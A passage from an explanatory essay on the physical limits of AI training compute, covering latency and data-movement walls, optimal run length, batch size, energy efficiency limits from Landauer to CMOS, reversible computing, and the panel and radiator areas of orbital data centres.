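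Large runs combine these methods because cutting the block along several sides creates less surface than cutting it into thin slices. Falcon-180B's training run, for example, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the smallest piece of work that keeps a server with eight H100s fully busy when it exchanges data with other servers over InfiniBand, a common type of network. The piece is a 26,400 by 26,400 section of a parameter matrix, multiplied by 591 tokens. For a model without experts, the number of servers that can work efficiently is then

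servers = (batch size × parameters) ÷ (4 × layers × 26,400² × 591).

The 4 arises because each layer has two matrices and the pipeline needs about two pieces of the batch for each layer. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a three-month run, the largest model that these servers can train has about 12 trillion parameters. Training it takes 300,000 servers, or 2.4 million H100s, and about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

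That calculation keeps the batch size and the number of layers fixed. The researchers also simulated training runs in which both grow with the model, and again got 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They set the limit at the point where utilisation falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain.

The same simulation gave a slightly higher limit for the older A100, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 is faster at arithmetic, but its memory and network didn't speed up as much. The researchers' equations imply that the limit is proportional to

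(network speed)⁴ × (memory speed)² ÷ (arithmetic speed)⁴.

Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed and leaving everything else unchanged would therefore lower the limit 16-fold. The new chip would still be at least as fast as the old one, but it would use a smaller share of its speed in large runs.

A run above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is still possible, but it uses chips less efficiently. In this range, doubling the number of chips typically makes the run 59 to 68 percent faster instead of 100 percent. This threshold is 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach it in late 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarised the analysis in 2024, also projected that this would take around three years.

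### Does the speed of light matter?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so it takes 0.5 microseconds to cover 100 metres and 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres.

Inside a building, other delays matter more than the time light takes to travel. A modern network switch takes about 0.5 microseconds to forward a packet, as long as light takes to travel 100 metres. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds for each multiplication, enough time for light to travel 1.8 kilometres. If engineers could remove every delay except the time light takes to cross 100 metres, the latency wall would rise 324-fold, to about 7 × 10³³ FLOP.

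The speed of light does limit how developers can divide work between distant sites. If chips 1,000 kilometres apart had to exchange results after every multiplication, a training step would take 2 seconds, and the upper limit on a three-month run would fall to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. A developer with several sites would therefore use data parallelism between them, so that the sites exchange results only once per step.

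Epoch AI tested this arrangement on a deliberately long network, an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre that connects the main data centre hubs in the US. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop and has to do so twice per step, so a 300-day run would have time for 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, that allows a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance isn't the main obstacle.

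The amount of data is a bigger problem than the signal delay. In each step, the sites have to exchange an adjustment for every parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, this takes about 5 seconds through a single switch that handles 51.2 terabits a second, 45 times the 110-millisecond signal delay. One switch per site would limit the run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but operators can install more switches and fibres. Epoch AI expects connections of 4 to 20 petabits a second to be achievable by 2030, which would allow 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

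Google has already trained a model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centres, according to its 2023 technical report, which doesn't make clear how far apart they were. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI named only the site in Texas.

### How long a run should last

Longer runs raise both limits because they have time for more steps. The limit on duration is economic. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* derives it from the choice of a developer who must finish a model by a fixed date and decide when to start. Starting earlier leaves more time for training but means using worse chips and methods.

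Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and that the developer keeps those available at the start. A run of length T then works at a fraction e^(−gT) of the speed that a run starting on the final date would have. Its useful output is proportional to

T × e^(−gT).

The slope of this expression is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT), which is zero when T = 1/g. If chips and methods together improve fivefold a year, g is ln 5, or 1.61, and the best length is 0.62 years, about 7.5 months.

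Epoch AI more recently estimated that each year, better algorithms make training 3 times as efficient and chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Together, these are a 4.05-fold improvement a year, which gives a duration of 8.6 months. Epoch AI rounds this to 9 months and gives a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The result depends only on the logarithm of the growth rate, so moderate disagreements about progress don't change it much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes several estimates of algorithmic progress. The lowest is a halving of the required compute every 8 months, and the highest is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year. With the same hardware trend, these give results of 9.0 and 7.1 months.

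The best length for a run depends more on what the developer can change while it is under way. The original analysis found that the best length was under 1.2 years if the developer could upgrade the hardware midway, but under 3 months if not. Training budgets were growing quickly, so a developer who waited to start could buy more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI now gives this effect less weight because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

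A run twice the optimal length still produces 74 percent of the maximum output, and a run half the optimal length produces 82 percent. The 9-month optimum is therefore a poor basis for a strict upper bound, and a full year or more would be safer.

Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the best length in May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute growth could slow once runs reach that length unless developers add chips faster.

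Both the latency wall and the efficiency limit grow with the square of the run length. Extending a run from 3 to 8.6 months therefore raises them about eightfold, to 1.8 × 10³² and 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Larger batches

The most promising way past the limits is to use larger batches, since doubling the batch size raises both limits fourfold. How far developers can increase the batch size depends on how the critical batch size grows with scale, and the evidence on this has changed since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made their estimate. They assumed that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, which puts it at about 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

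*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found faster growth, with critical batch size proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. At the roughly 250 trillion tokens of such a run, this law gives a critical batch size of 100 to 130 million tokens, depending on which published constant is used (17.75 in Epoch AI's article or 22.91 in *Power Lines* (2025)). When Epoch AI put the law into the full model, utilisation dropped at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

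A later paper, *Power Lines*, also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens. A small test in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) provides a rough check on the numbers. For a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, the law predicts a critical batch size of about 1 million tokens. The test used batches of up to 2 million tokens and found almost no loss in quality, so the law doesn't seem too optimistic at this scale.

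But a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use 24,000 times as many tokens as that test, so a small error in the exponent would lead to a large error in the extrapolation. An even steeper law from DeepSeek's research would raise the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. That law may also describe a different quantity. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model, and a law for one may not hold for the other.

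### Shallower and sparser models

Halving the number of layers also raises both limits fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the models in the Chinchilla study to infer how depth grows, but that study hadn't tested whether the depth it used was the best choice. Some experiments suggest that depth could be reduced. According to Epoch AI, researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss in performance. It is unclear whether a model trained with fewer layers from the start would do as well.

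Mixture-of-experts models divide each batch among the experts, so each multiplication involves fewer tokens and the chips have to move more data per operation. But these models may also tolerate larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch can grow with the square root of the number of experts, which makes the two effects cancel exactly in their formula. Their simulation gives a somewhat higher limit for these models on H100s, 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but there is little evidence for the assumption about batches.

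### Faster links

Better hardware can raise the limits too. The researchers simulated H100s with shorter delays, and with NVLink, the fast connection that Nvidia uses inside a server, extended to the whole cluster. The table gives the largest efficient three-month run in each case:

| Hardware | Ordinary models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
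| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Either improvement alone gives at most a 20-fold gain, but the two together give a gain of more than 1,000-fold. Achieving both soon is unlikely, because a tenfold cut in delays is perhaps the most that current technology allows. According to Epoch AI, delays have improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of chip performance.

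### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts at a problem. The attempts don't depend on one another, so chips can generate them all at the same time, even on different continents. Each attempt is slow, however, because the model has to finish one token before it starts the next.

With 100 layers, two multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 18 seconds. If the developer waits for all the answers before adjusting the model, a three-month run has time for only about 430,000 rounds, compared with 2.2 billion steps in ordinary training. However, a delay of 110 milliseconds between sites hardly matters when each round takes 18 seconds.

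The size of such a run depends on how many attempts the developer makes in each round. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters, generating and training on one answer takes 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A thousand attempts per round would bring the whole run to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a million would bring it to about 3.5 × 10²⁸. Reinforcement learning has its own critical batch size, the number of parallel attempts beyond which adding more teaches the model little. A developer could also start new attempts before the previous round has finished, but the model would then learn from answers generated by a slightly outdated version of itself.

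## How much computing a joule can buy

Electricity also limits a training run, because a site can supply only so many joules during the run (a watt is one joule per second) and its chips can do only so many operations with each joule. Dividing the H100's 8-bit peak rate by its 700 watts gives 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Newer chips do more per joule, and how much further they can improve depends on which features of today's chips engineers manage to replace.

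### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information produces heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. But the laws of physics never merge two different states of an isolated system into one, so the difference between a bit that was 0 and a bit that was 1 has to survive somewhere. As Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the difference either moves to another bit, in which case the computer hasn't erased it, or moves into the random motion of molecules as heat.

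The amount of heat follows from the definition of entropy, k ln W, where W is the number of states a system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states and an erased bit has one, so erasing it lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T, that takes heat of kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin (27°C) this is

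1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

so a joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that operates at an estimated five times Landauer's limit at −269°C (about 4.2 kelvin), where the limit is 71 times lower than at room temperature. A perfect refrigerator working between those temperatures would release 71 joules into the room for every joule it removed from the chip, so the bit would use five times the room-temperature limit in total, and real refrigerators are much less efficient.

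### From erasures to FLOP

To turn erasures into FLOP, we need to know how many bits an operation erases. In a rough note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. Allowing a little more for intermediate results gives 10 erasures per FLOP. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

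Conventional circuits erase more than 10 bits, because they lose information at every gate and not just at the end. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, so the gate loses log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. With random inputs this happens three times in four, so the average loss is 1.19 bits. A full adder, which adds three bits, also loses 1.19 bits on average, and a half adder, which adds two, loses 0.5.

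A standard 4-bit multiplier has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. If the inputs to every gate are random, it erases

16 × 1.19 + 8 × 1.19 + 4 × 0.5 ≈ 31 bits.

The same design for 8-bit whole numbers erases about 137 bits. Floating-point numbers fall in between, because an 8-bit format may have only 4 significant bits and use the rest for the sign and the size of the number. The multiplication then erases about 31 bits, plus those erased in rounding and handling the size. At 31 to 137 erasures per operation, the limit is 2.5 × 10¹⁸ to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, up to an order of magnitude below Forethought's.

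A better design could also erase far fewer than 10 bits per FLOP. Matrix multiplication uses each input many times, so the chip doesn't have to discard its inputs after each operation. Multiplying two matrices of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP, but the inputs hold only 1.6 × 10⁹ bits at 8 bits per number. A computer that erased only those inputs, once, at the end, would erase less than a thousandth of a bit per FLOP. Forethought's 3 × 10¹⁹ is therefore a reasonable guess for circuits that discard information as they go, not a strict upper bound.

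Forethought's figure for today's chips depends on the number format and on how much of the site's power we count. NVIDIA gives peak rates for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at 4-bit training, which implies about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a Blackwell chip.

| Chip | Format | Power counted | FLOP per joule |
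|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | chip only | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| H100 | 8-bit | chip only | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 4-bit | all IT equipment | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| Rubin | 16-bit | whole site | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Rubin | 8-bit | whole site | 7 × 10¹² |
| Rubin | 4-bit | whole site | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The figure of 10¹³ operations per joule was about 3.5 times too high for an H100 computing at 8 bits, the format Forethought used for its limit. Rubin comes close to that figure at 8 bits and exceeds it at 4. The difference hardly matters for a gap of more than six orders of magnitude, but it does for the much smaller gap between today's chips and the limits of the technology they use.

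### The limit for conventional chips

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which a transistor or wire represents a bit by holding electric charge or not. When the bit changes, the circuit dumps the stored energy as heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far engineers could reduce this energy without abandoning the technology. They consider 4-bit operations and add the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

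energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²).

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire holds per volt. The calculation assumes one wire per transistor switch and uses these ranges:

| Input | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
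| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The energy per switch has to be well above Landauer's limit because heat makes charges jump at random. The chance that a bit flips by accident falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At E = kT ln 2 the chance is one half, so the bit stores nothing. At the optimistic value of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules the chance is still about 1 in 1,400, which would make it hard to build a processor. At 10⁻¹⁹ joules the chance is about 3 in 100 billion.

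Ho and his co-authors base their estimate of the number of switches on the 4-bit multiplier described above. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 10 percent switch in a given operation, so the minimum is 30. The upper figure allows for control circuits and for designs in which more of the transistors switch. The H100's transistor count supports a large allowance, since the chip has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve such operations, that leaves ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

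The wires are harder to improve than the transistors. Their capacitance per metre stayed at about the pessimistic value from 2007 to 2022, so the optimistic value assumes a tenfold improvement of which there has been no sign. Voltage matters most because energy rises with its square. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that level "on" and "off" differ so little that error correction would probably use up the energy saved. Ho and colleagues cite one analysis that puts the lowest total energy at around 0.2 volts and another that puts the minimum for practical chips at 0.5 volts.

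If we take the geometric midpoint of every range, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP and the wires 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations of values and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because in many combinations either the transistors or the wires use far more energy than at the midpoint, and that larger term makes up most of the total.

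The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range is a factor of 14 either way, from 3.3 × 10¹⁴ to 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. By the definitions used here, the result is a point estimate of where the bound lies, though Ho and colleagues call it an upper bound. By their own account, chips have an even chance of passing it. They also point out that an estimate from 2005 came without a range, which makes it unclear whether later chips have contradicted it.

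The often-quoted factor of 200 comes from converting this estimate to 16 bits. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times the energy, so the limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves. At 8 bits the limit is 1.2 × 10¹⁵, about 420 times the H100's efficiency and 170 times Rubin's. Multiplying Forethought's 10¹³ by 200 would give 2 × 10¹⁵, which is somewhat too high at 8 bits.

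Even 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule may be optimistic, because the calculation counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, according to the same paper, so reading 8 bits takes as much energy as about 110 of the H100's 8-bit operations, or about 47,000 operations at the engineering limit. Unless memory improved too, a chip at that limit would have to use each number it fetched tens of thousands of times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the memory reads.

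### One gigawatt for 100 days

A site that supplies 1 gigawatt for 100 days delivers 10⁹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10¹⁵ joules. If all of it goes to computing at full utilisation, the largest possible run is:

| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, 8-bit | 2.3 × 10¹² | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Forethought's figure for today | 10¹³ | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Engineering limit, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10³¹ FLOP |
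| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP |

Landauer's limit doesn't help forecast training runs in 2030, because developers would reach some other limit long before it. It allows a run about ten thousand times larger than the latency wall of 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The engineering limit is closer but probably won't matter by 2030 either. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading chips has doubled every two years. Four more years at that rate would raise Rubin's 8-bit efficiency from 7 × 10¹² to 2.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and the gigawatt site's largest run to 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On the same trend, chips would reach the central estimate of the engineering limit around 2041, or around 2034 if the true limit is at the bottom of the 90 percent range.

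The past trend is a better guide to 2030 than either limit, although it is only an analogy. The engineering limit is still useful for rejecting extreme forecasts. Chips could become 1,000 times more efficient than Rubin by 2030 only with a new technology, or if Ho and colleagues' estimate is off by nearly a factor of ten.

Recent gains have also been uneven, because designers have favoured short number formats. Rubin does about 6 times as many 8-bit operations as the H100 per joule used by the whole site, but only about 3 times as many 16-bit operations. Designers can't keep shortening the formats for long after reaching 4 bits.

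### Computing without erasing

Landauer's analysis showed that a logical operation has to release kT ln 2 of heat only if it loses information. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had speculated that every logical operation had to release this much. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be worked out from its output, and there is no minimum amount of heat it must release.

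Engineers can build any computation from reversible gates such as the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

Such gates leave intermediate results behind, and a computer with limited memory eventually has to clear them. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to do this without erasing information. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer and then runs the program backwards until its memory returns to its initial state.

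Running backwards takes extra time, and storing the whole history takes a lot of memory. The computer can instead save a few checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. According to *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026), each additional checkpoint doubles the length of the longest program that can finish without erasing, but nearly triples the work. With 8 checkpoints, the longest such program has 128 steps, and Bennett's method runs it in 2,187 moves, about 17 per step.

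At any practical speed, those extra moves use energy too. Thumann and Soloveichik therefore ask when a computer should erase instead of making them. If an erasure uses less energy than one reversible move, erasing everything is always best. If it uses more, the best schedule for a long program alternates between a stretch of reversible moves and a single erasure. For example, suppose an erasure uses 8 times the energy of a move and the computer has room for 4 checkpoints. The best schedule advances 4 steps with 9 moves and one erasure, which together use as much energy as 17 moves. Erasing after every step would use as much as 36 moves.

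Reversible logic can save energy long before chips approach Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 per erased bit. An ordinary chip erases a bit by dumping its charge, which releases far more energy than that limit. To recover the charge, the circuit needs a path to return it, and *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing reversible circuits, points out that this path exists only if the circuit reverses the computation.

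The charge also has to move slowly. Charging a wire suddenly wastes ½CV², where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. Raising the voltage gradually, which engineers call adiabatic operation, wastes only about CV² × RC ÷ t, where R is the resistance and t is the charging time, as long as t is much longer than RC. Doubling t halves the loss.

Running chips more slowly to save energy is a poor trade at recent prices. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100 and calculate that its electricity costs about $3,000 over five years. Two chips at half speed would do the same work with half the energy. If each cost as much as an H100, the developer would spend another $30,000 to save $1,500 on electricity. Reversible chips would have to be much cheaper, or electricity much scarcer, for this to make sense. Slower chips would also lower the latency wall.

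### Reversible chips built so far

Michael Frank has worked on this problem since the 1990s. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that he was first interested in AI but changed direction when he realised how much energy it would use. He now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank calls it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers and reuses energy.

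A 30 percent saving equals one year of ordinary progress at Epoch AI's rate. Three months earlier, Vaire had claimed 50 percent from initial tests (Kahn, 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*), although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Vaire's first chip is also far simpler than an AI chip. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on the power supply and limited the logic to shift registers and adders.

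*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) argues that power supplies have been the main obstacle to reversible computing for decades. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. A reversible chip takes in about as much power as a conventional one, so it saves energy only if the supply recovers most of that energy on every cycle. Ordinary inductors, the coils that store the returning energy, lose too much of it.

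DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors instead. He calculates that a single layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer. Converting an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

Superconducting logic has come closest to Landauer's limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that released 24 kT per junction, the basic switching element. That is 35 times the limit of kT ln 2 at the adder's operating temperature, not counting the energy used for cooling. These experiments support the claim that reversible computing can work, but they give no reason to expect it in the AI chips of 2030.

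### The quantum speed limit

Reversible computers have no known minimum energy per operation, but quantum mechanics still limits their speed. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore do at most

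2E ÷ πħ

operations per second, or 6 × 10³³ for each joule. This isn't comparable with the FLOP per joule above, because the computer doesn't use the energy up. It only has to contain it, and could in principle keep the same joule for ever.

Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer, which gives the loosest bound in this section. By E = mc², the computer contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could do at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, no matter how its designer divided the work. Reaching that rate would require converting all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd also calculated that if it made one error in 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

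### How many joules there could be

The other way to do more computing is to use more energy. Forethought estimates how much more energy AI could use without human constraints such as regulation. It puts AI chips' current share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent, since data centres use 1 to 1.5 percent and AI accounts for 10 to 20 percent of that. Raising this share to between 10 and 30 percent would multiply AI's energy use by 100. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude.

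The world uses electricity at an average rate of roughly 3.5 terawatts, so the factor of 3,000 implies about 10¹⁶ watts. Sunlight at the Earth's surface averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, so solar panels that convert 20 percent of it would have to cover more than half of the planet, oceans included, to supply that much power. If Forethought's starting point is all energy use and not just electricity, even panels that converted all of the sunlight would have to cover more than half. The factor of 100 is much less extreme, but how much power developers can get this decade depends on grids and construction, which the estimate leaves out.

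Forethought adds another 9 orders of magnitude for capturing all the light the Sun emits. Geometry supports this figure. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, R, and the Earth blocks a disc of its own radius, r. The share that reaches the Earth is therefore

πr² ÷ 4πR² = (r ÷ 2R)².

With Earth's radius r = 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun R = 150 million kilometres, Earth intercepts about 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. To capture the rest, people would have to surround the Sun with solar panels.

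## Data centres in orbit: the area of panels and radiators

Several companies plan to put AI chips in orbit around the Earth and run them on solar power. In October, Beals (2026) announced that the first test satellite for Google's Project Suncatcher was in orbit (*Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). It carries four of Google's AI chips and about a kilowatt of solar panels (Free Press Journal, *AI Data Centres In Space?*). In November, the US Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Riley, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). SpaceX expects to launch the first of them in 2027.

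Nobody has built a large data centre in orbit, but its largest parts would be solar panels and radiators, and their areas can be derived from the strength of sunlight and the Stefan–Boltzmann constant.

### How a satellite gets rid of heat

On the ground, air and water carry heat away from the chips. Space has neither, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiation, the infrared light that every warm surface gives off. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power:

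power = ε × σ × area × T⁴,

where T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε compares the surface with a perfect emitter, for which it is 1. At 300 kelvin (27°C) a perfect emitter gives off 459 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so at an emissivity of 0.9 each square metre of panel sheds

2 × 0.9 × 459 ≈ 827 watts.

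Shedding 150 kilowatts, about the heat of one rack of AI chips, takes 181 square metres of radiator panel. Shedding a gigawatt takes 1.2 square kilometres.

The radiator also absorbs some heat, which raises these figures. It absorbs least when edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth. Even then, each square metre absorbs about 110 watts of the Earth's infrared, because the Earth fills so much of the view from 600 kilometres up. Radiating the 150 kilowatts then takes 209 square metres. If one side faced the Sun, the area would rise to 335 square metres, even with white paint that absorbed only 20 percent of the sunlight.

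### Hotter radiators are smaller

Because the power grows with the fourth power of temperature, a modest rise in temperature shrinks the radiator a lot. These figures leave out absorbed heat:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Area for 150 kW | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40°C | 302 W | 497 m² | 3.3 km² |
| 27°C | 827 W | 181 m² | 1.2 km² |
| 60°C | 1,257 W | 119 m² | 0.8 km² |
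| 97°C | 1,916 W | 78 m² | 0.5 km² |

The chips' maximum temperature limits how far down this table a designer can go, because heat flows from the chips to the radiator only if the chips are hotter. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) notes that modern chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85°C and that liquid coolant typically runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip. That caps the coolant at perhaps 40 to 60°C. Elon Musk has named 97°C as a target for chips in orbit, according to Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите*. Hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner, which matters more in orbit, where no technician can replace them.

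### Solar panels need more area

Sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun carries 1,361 watts per square metre. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google's study for the project, assume cells that convert 22 percent of it and cover 90 percent of the panel. Each square metre then yields

1,361 × 0.22 × 0.9 ≈ 269 watts,

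so 150 kilowatts take 557 square metres and a gigawatt takes 3.7 square kilometres. That is about three times the area of a radiator at 27°C and nearly five times that of one at 60°C. The radiator would need as much area as the solar panels only if it were as cold as −46°C.

For the same reason, a heat pump, which could make the radiator hotter than the chips, doesn't help. Raising the radiator's temperature from 50 to 97°C would cut the area needed to radiate 150 kilowatts from 135 to 90 square metres. But even a perfect pump would use 22 kilowatts, which would take 81 square metres of solar panels to supply. Forethought also judged that pumping is not worth the trouble.

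The solar figures assume constant sunlight. Google and SpaceX plan to get close to that with a "dawn-dusk" orbit, which follows the line between day and night. In an orbit that is sunlit only 60 percent of the time, the same average power would take 928 square metres of panels, plus batteries. Google's study estimates that a panel in orbit produces up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground, while Forethought estimates three to five times. The estimates differ mostly because Google compares with a panel at middle latitudes and Forethought with one at a good site.

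### Checking SpaceX's satellite

SpaceX presented its first design, AI1, in June 2026. SpaceX's *Starmind* describes it as 70 metres wide and 20 metres high, with a computing load of 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Telepolis.pl's *Serwerownia w kosmosie. Musk odpala projekt AI1* (2026) adds that AI1 has 110 square metres of radiators.

By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, radiators of that size have to be at 48°C to shed 120 kilowatts and at 67°C to shed 150. The first temperature is within Forethought's range for coolant and the second is slightly above it. The 110 square metres must be the area of one side. If the figure counted both sides of a 55-square-metre panel, the surface would have to reach 131°C at peak, which is too hot for the chips.

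The solar panels pass a similar test. Naked Science reports that SpaceX's panels yield 250 watts per square metre, so generating 150 kilowatts would take 600 square metres of panels. The panels and radiators together would fill about half of a 70-by-20-metre rectangle.

By October SpaceX had enlarged the satellite. Naked Science describes a 250-kilowatt version with about 1,000 square metres of solar cells and 230 square metres of radiators, which would have to be at 48°C. It calls the 250 kilowatts an average, but Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* gives an average of 175 kilowatts and a peak of 250.

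These satellites may use Kyber Galaxy, a computer that Nvidia announced in December and that contains 72 of its Rubin chips. According to *«Кибергалактика» Маска и Хуанга получит солнечные панели размером с три теннисных корта* (2026), it gives off about 200 kilowatts of heat and needs a solar panel the size of three tennis courts. Three courts cover 782 square metres, and a panel of that area would supply 196 kilowatts at 250 watts per square metre.

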